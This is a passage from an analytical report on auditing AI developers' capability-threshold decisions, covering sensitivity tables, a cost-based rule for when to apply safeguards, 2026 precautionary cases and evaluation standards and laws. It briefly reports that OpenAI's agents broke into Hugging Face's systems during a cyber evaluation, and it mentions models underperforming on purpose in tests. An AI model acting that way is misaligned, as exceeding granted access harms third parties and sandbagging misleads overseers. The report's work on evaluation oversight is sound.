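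One remedy is to accept an answer only if it includes a check that could have contradicted it. To address bias in the follow-up interviews, for example, Anthropic would have to do more than say it considered the risk. It could contact all 16 respondents and publish how many changed their answers in each direction.

Checklists also depend on the auditor's judgment. METR called the selective follow-up a minor problem, but one could fairly call it significant, since undoing it changes the result whenever a single dissenter is enough to block a finding. A checklist can't remove such disagreements, but it makes them specific, because a reader can see which rating to dispute and work out what follows from a different one. Having two auditors score the case separately would show how much the verdict depends on the auditor.

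A determined critic can also use the seven rules to discredit any number, because every evaluation has debatable assumptions. Lo Piano and colleagues warn about people who exaggerate uncertainty to defeat a regulator's assessment. METR avoided this by judging the argument and the conclusion separately, and it accepted a conclusion even after criticizing the supporting argument in detail. Auditors who list faults should have to say whether they think the conclusion is wrong.

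All these remedies require an auditor the company doesn't control. GovAI welcomes Anthropic's risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has had the power to request an outside review of the reports. Mowshowitz points out that the Trust didn't request one for the August report.

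## Reporting the result and deciding when it is fragile

An outside auditor reports to people who didn't run the tests, such as a company's board or a regulator. These readers have to decide whether to keep, add or drop safeguards, so they need to know what would change the threshold decision. The auditor can usually explain this on one page, with the full table of results attached.

The auditor should open the report with the decision and the exact wording and date of the threshold, since developers reword their thresholds. The auditor should then list the assumption sets they tried and say when they fixed that list. Next, they should give the share of sets that reverse the decision, the two or three inputs that matter most, and the smallest change that would reverse the decision. They should also state what they didn't vary, because a reader can't work that out from the results.

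Readers need to know both the share of assumption sets that reverse a decision and the smallest number of changes that can reverse it. For example, two decisions might each depend on ten yes-or-no assumptions, which gives 1,024 assumption sets. Decision A reverses only if three particular assumptions all differ from the developer's choices. Decision B reverses only if one particular assumption differs and two particular others stay the same. Each decision reverses in 128 sets, or 12.5%, but reversing Decision A takes at least three changes, while reversing Decision B can take only one.

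If an auditor tests enough assumptions, almost any decision will turn out to be fragile to at least one of them. The auditor should therefore name the assumption, as in "fragile to the combination rule".

### A model report on Astra's biology rating

This is what the report might look like for the 12 versions of the Astra decision worked through earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, as a precaution (September 2026; threshold wording of April 2025). |
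| Assumption sets | 12: two treatments of refusals, two selections of tests, three combination rules. |
| Share that reverse it | 7 of 12. Under "any test above its cut-off", 0 of 4. Under "more than half", 3 of 4. Under "all", 4 of 4. |
| Inputs that matter most | Combination rule (total-order index 91%), then refusals and choice of tests (17% each), with equal weights. |
| Smallest change that flips it | One. If OpenAI's rule is "more than half", counting refusals as wrong or dropping two tests is enough. If its rule is "any", only a switch to "all" is. |
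| Not varied | Expert cut-offs, graders, elicitation, model version, OpenAI's other evidence, and the premise that laboratory skill is what stops novices. A lower cut-off on ProtocolQA would favour High. |
| Auditor's view | Fragile to the combination rule. No reason found to lift the safeguards. |

OpenAI's later rating of GPT-6 Sol suggests that its working rule is looser than "more than half". If so, the decision is less fragile than it looks from "7 of 12". OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing the rule.

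### When to treat a threshold as crossed

Even a fragile decision has to be made, and it depends on how likely the model is to be over the threshold and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold. A false alarm puts safeguards on a model that is below it, at a cost of *F*. A miss leaves them off a model that is above it, at a cost of *M*. The expected cost of a mistake is then:

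- with safeguards: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- without safeguards: *p* × *M*

Safeguards are the cheaper choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*. Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, so the rule is to act when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

| A miss costs this many times as much as a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

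*M* should be the expected cost of a miss, because most misses would not lead to a catastrophe. Suppose an unprotected model over the threshold has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $200 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. If safeguards cost $10 million a year and would prevent all of that harm, a miss costs $190 million after subtracting the money saved on safeguards. The company should then act if the probability that the model is over the threshold is above 10/200, or 5%. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, that figure rises to 10%.

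Much of the cost of a false alarm falls on the developer and its customers, while most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. A developer that counted only a tenth of the $200 million in harm from a miss would wait until the probability passed 50%. This is a good reason for a regulator, or at least someone outside the company, to set the cost ratio.

An auditor can also use the rule to infer from a company's decision how it weighs the two errors. A company that leaves safeguards off a model despite estimating a 10% chance that it has the dangerous capability is acting as if a miss were less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. The company may have good reasons for that weighting, but it should have to state them.

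The rule makes testing pointless when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the company should act whenever the probability that the model has the dangerous capability exceeds 0.01%, and no existing test can push the probability that low. It would then make more sense to apply the safeguards to every capable model and spend the testing budget on checking that the safeguards work.

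### Getting a probability out of an audit

An audit doesn't supply *p*, because a share of assumption sets isn't a probability. To get one, the auditor needs three further judgments:

*p* = *W* × *a* + (1 − *W*) × *b*

*W* is the total weight of the assumption sets that put the model over the threshold, with each set weighted by its plausibility. *a* is the chance that a model with a result over the threshold really is over it, and *b* is the chance that a model with a clean result is over it anyway.

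Suppose a developer concludes that its model is below a threshold, and the auditor puts 80% of the weight on assumption sets that agree. If the chance that the model is above the threshold is 50% under the sets that disagree (*a*) and 3% under those that agree (*b*), the overall chance (*p*) is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.03, or 12.4%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add the safeguards, even though most of the weight supports its conclusion.

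These inputs are guesses, so the auditor should vary them too. With *a* from 30% to 70% and *b* from 1% to 6%, *p* ranges from 6.8% to 18.8%, and the advice doesn't change.

If every assumption set agrees that the model is below the threshold, *p* equals *b*. The developer can then leave the safeguards off if *b* is 3% but not if it is 6%, however robust the result. The value of *b* depends mostly on problems outside the table of assumptions, such as a bottleneck nobody tested, a weak harness in every run, or a model that underperformed on purpose. Past cases would help to estimate it. For example, the developer could count how often a later, better test overturned a clean result.

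The combination rule shouldn't get a weight, because it isn't a claim about the model. "Any" suits someone who fears misses, and "all" suits someone who fears false alarms. An auditor who moves on to the cost rule should drop the combination rule from the list and ask how likely a model with these four scores is to be over the threshold. This removes the input that caused most of the variance in the Astra example and replaces it with an open argument about how bad each kind of error is.

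### Acting on a fragile decision

If the decision is fragile because of something measurable, such as the token budget, more testing may settle it. A perfect test is worth at most the smaller of the two expected costs above, and a real test is worth less because it can be wrong. With the figures from the $200 billion example, the limit is $9.5 million when *p* is 5% and about $1 million when *p* is 0.5%. Testing is therefore most valuable for models whose *p* is close to the break-even probability.

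If the decision is fragile because people disagree about how much evidence should trigger safeguards, more testing won't help much. Whoever has the authority has to decide how much is enough and write down why.

A developer can often choose an intermediate option, such as monitoring. Suppose monitoring costs $2 million and prevents 60% of the $200 million in expected harm, while full safeguards cost $10 million and prevent all of it. Monitoring is worth its cost once *p* passes 1.7%, and full safeguards are better above 10%. Between those figures, a developer should monitor the model and keep testing.

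None of this works for published weights, where the developer has to resolve the doubt before release. For models whose weights are not published, a precaution should come with a review date and a statement of what result would justify lifting it. Otherwise it may become permanent because nobody runs the study.

### Precautionary decisions in 2026

OpenAI's handling of Astra's cyber abilities is the clearest recent example. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. It settled on that rating on 1 September, when the precautions had been in place for 25 days, so the August warning was correct by the company's own later judgment.

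Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is a weak standard, because nobody can rule out a dangerous ability in any capable model. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a more useful statement would be "we put the chance above 5%". The uncertainty is also easily lost when others report the result. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined Astra presented a Critical risk, while the company's own post that day said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

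The pauses that summer had more than one cause. OpenAI halted some reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after its agents, during a cyber evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. The threshold announcement led to the pause on Astra work that didn't meet OpenAI's stricter security requirements. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, citing both developments, and restarted it on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. An auditor who attributed all these delays to the threshold decision would overstate how much delay it caused.

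Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. It also noted that in February Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued. Under the cost rule, a pause prevents less harm when a rival has an equally dangerous model, so a higher probability is needed to justify one. This argument is weaker when applied to safeguards that let a company keep releasing models.

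In biology, Anthropic protected Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as if they met both of its weapons thresholds, not just the lower one. It therefore did not have to settle before release whether a model can replace a world-class specialist.

As a precaution, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a true score of 60%, and measured scores have a standard error of 5 points. A model exactly at the critical level would score below 60% half the time. An alert threshold of 52% would catch about 95% of such models but cause more false alarms. The margin works only if the threshold stays fixed, so an auditor should ask Google DeepMind for a record of every change to its alert thresholds.

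### What false alarms cost

The best public evidence on these drawbacks is Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flagged a question as touching on a protected topic, the system passed it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. This affected researchers as well as people who wanted help with a lab result or a biology course. Anthropic chose the broad block because the alternative was to delay the whole model's release by weeks or months.

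In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the original switches had been unnecessary. If the cost of the safeguards fell in proportion, the break-even probability in the earlier example would drop from 5% to 0.75%, so better classifiers would make precaution worthwhile on much weaker evidence.

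The loss to legitimate users probably fell by less than that. Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, which are likely to be among the most valuable uses. Anthropic gives verified life scientists looser safeguards on some of its other models and plans similar access to its most capable ones.

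Fable 5 did meet the lower threshold, so even a correct threshold decision would have blocked some of this vaccine research. The auditor should count as *F* only the burden that a correct "below" finding would have avoided.

In cybersecurity, a false alarm can reduce safety. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. While defenders wait for such a tool, flaws that attackers might find by other means go unfixed. OpenAI also said the security upgrades caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it hasn't given a dollar figure.

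### What standards and laws ask for

An outsider can apply the cost rule only with enough information to redo the audit. The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests (McCaslin et al.) comes close to requiring that information on some points. Its 28 criteria include reporting the number of runs, the statistical uncertainty, what results would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. A developer that uses a rule such as "three of five tests above the cut-off" need only state it to explain how the tests led to the conclusion. That explanation is missing for Astra.

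STREAM also asks for results under different test conditions, such as other tools or safeguards, but a report gets full credit if it states that nobody ran such tests and explains why. The standard doesn't ask anyone to vary assumptions together. In its invented example of good reporting, a score rises from 52.6% to 63.7% after two simultaneous changes, a larger token limit and taking the best of five attempts, so a reader can't tell which one mattered.

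Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 and compared them on 23 criteria. Sixteen criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by one or more. No report even partly met the remaining seven of the 23.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. Comments on the voluntary guidance closed on 31 March, and a search in December found no final version. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft discusses sensitivity analysis and warns that the usual statistics may not account for prompt format. It also recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each question, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models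 in more than 500 benchmark runs, wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a separate draft on measuring uplift for comment until 22 February.

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. They are also expected to leave safety margins for problems such as weak elicitation, and to send the Office sample inputs and outputs from relevant evaluations. Unlike the public, the Office can request more samples, so it could regrade some answers.

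California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but that penalty has little force where the framework is vague. For example, OpenAI's framework doesn't say how many warnings make a model High, so the number of warnings alone couldn't prove a breach.

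In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the procedure. Later amendments weakened the act, bringing it close to California's law, and apparently removed that requirement.

| Standard or law | Must developers show robustness? | Can outsiders recompute the result? |
|---|---|---|
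| STREAM (voluntary) | No, though they should report alternative tests or say there were none | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 (voluntary draft) | No, though it discusses sensitivity analysis | Partly, if developers publish results by question |
| EU Code of Practice | Not directly; it asks for safety margins | The AI Office can, for samples it requests |
| California, SB 53 | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No |

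None of the five requires a developer to show that a threshold decision survives other defensible assumptions, and none gives the public enough information to check whether it does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a first step. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own practices and disclose evidence, and it gives government bodies power to verify their claims. The report accepts that California still has to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, is more critical. It argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

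Pressure for mandatory audits is growing, and LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want them. A law requiring audits would need to specify what the auditor receives, because an auditor with access to the model but not the stored answers would have to pay to rerun every test.

Most of the information missing for Astra's High rating would fit in a small spreadsheet. The four tests have 646 questions in total. A file with one row per question, marked right, wrong or refused, plus each expert's anonymous scores, would let anyone recompute the result under every scoring rule, cut-off and combination rule discussed here. The file wouldn't need to include the questions or answers, so it would be of almost no help to someone planning an attack. Regrading the free-text answers would still require the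 transcripts, which a developer could show to a government institute or another trusted reviewer.
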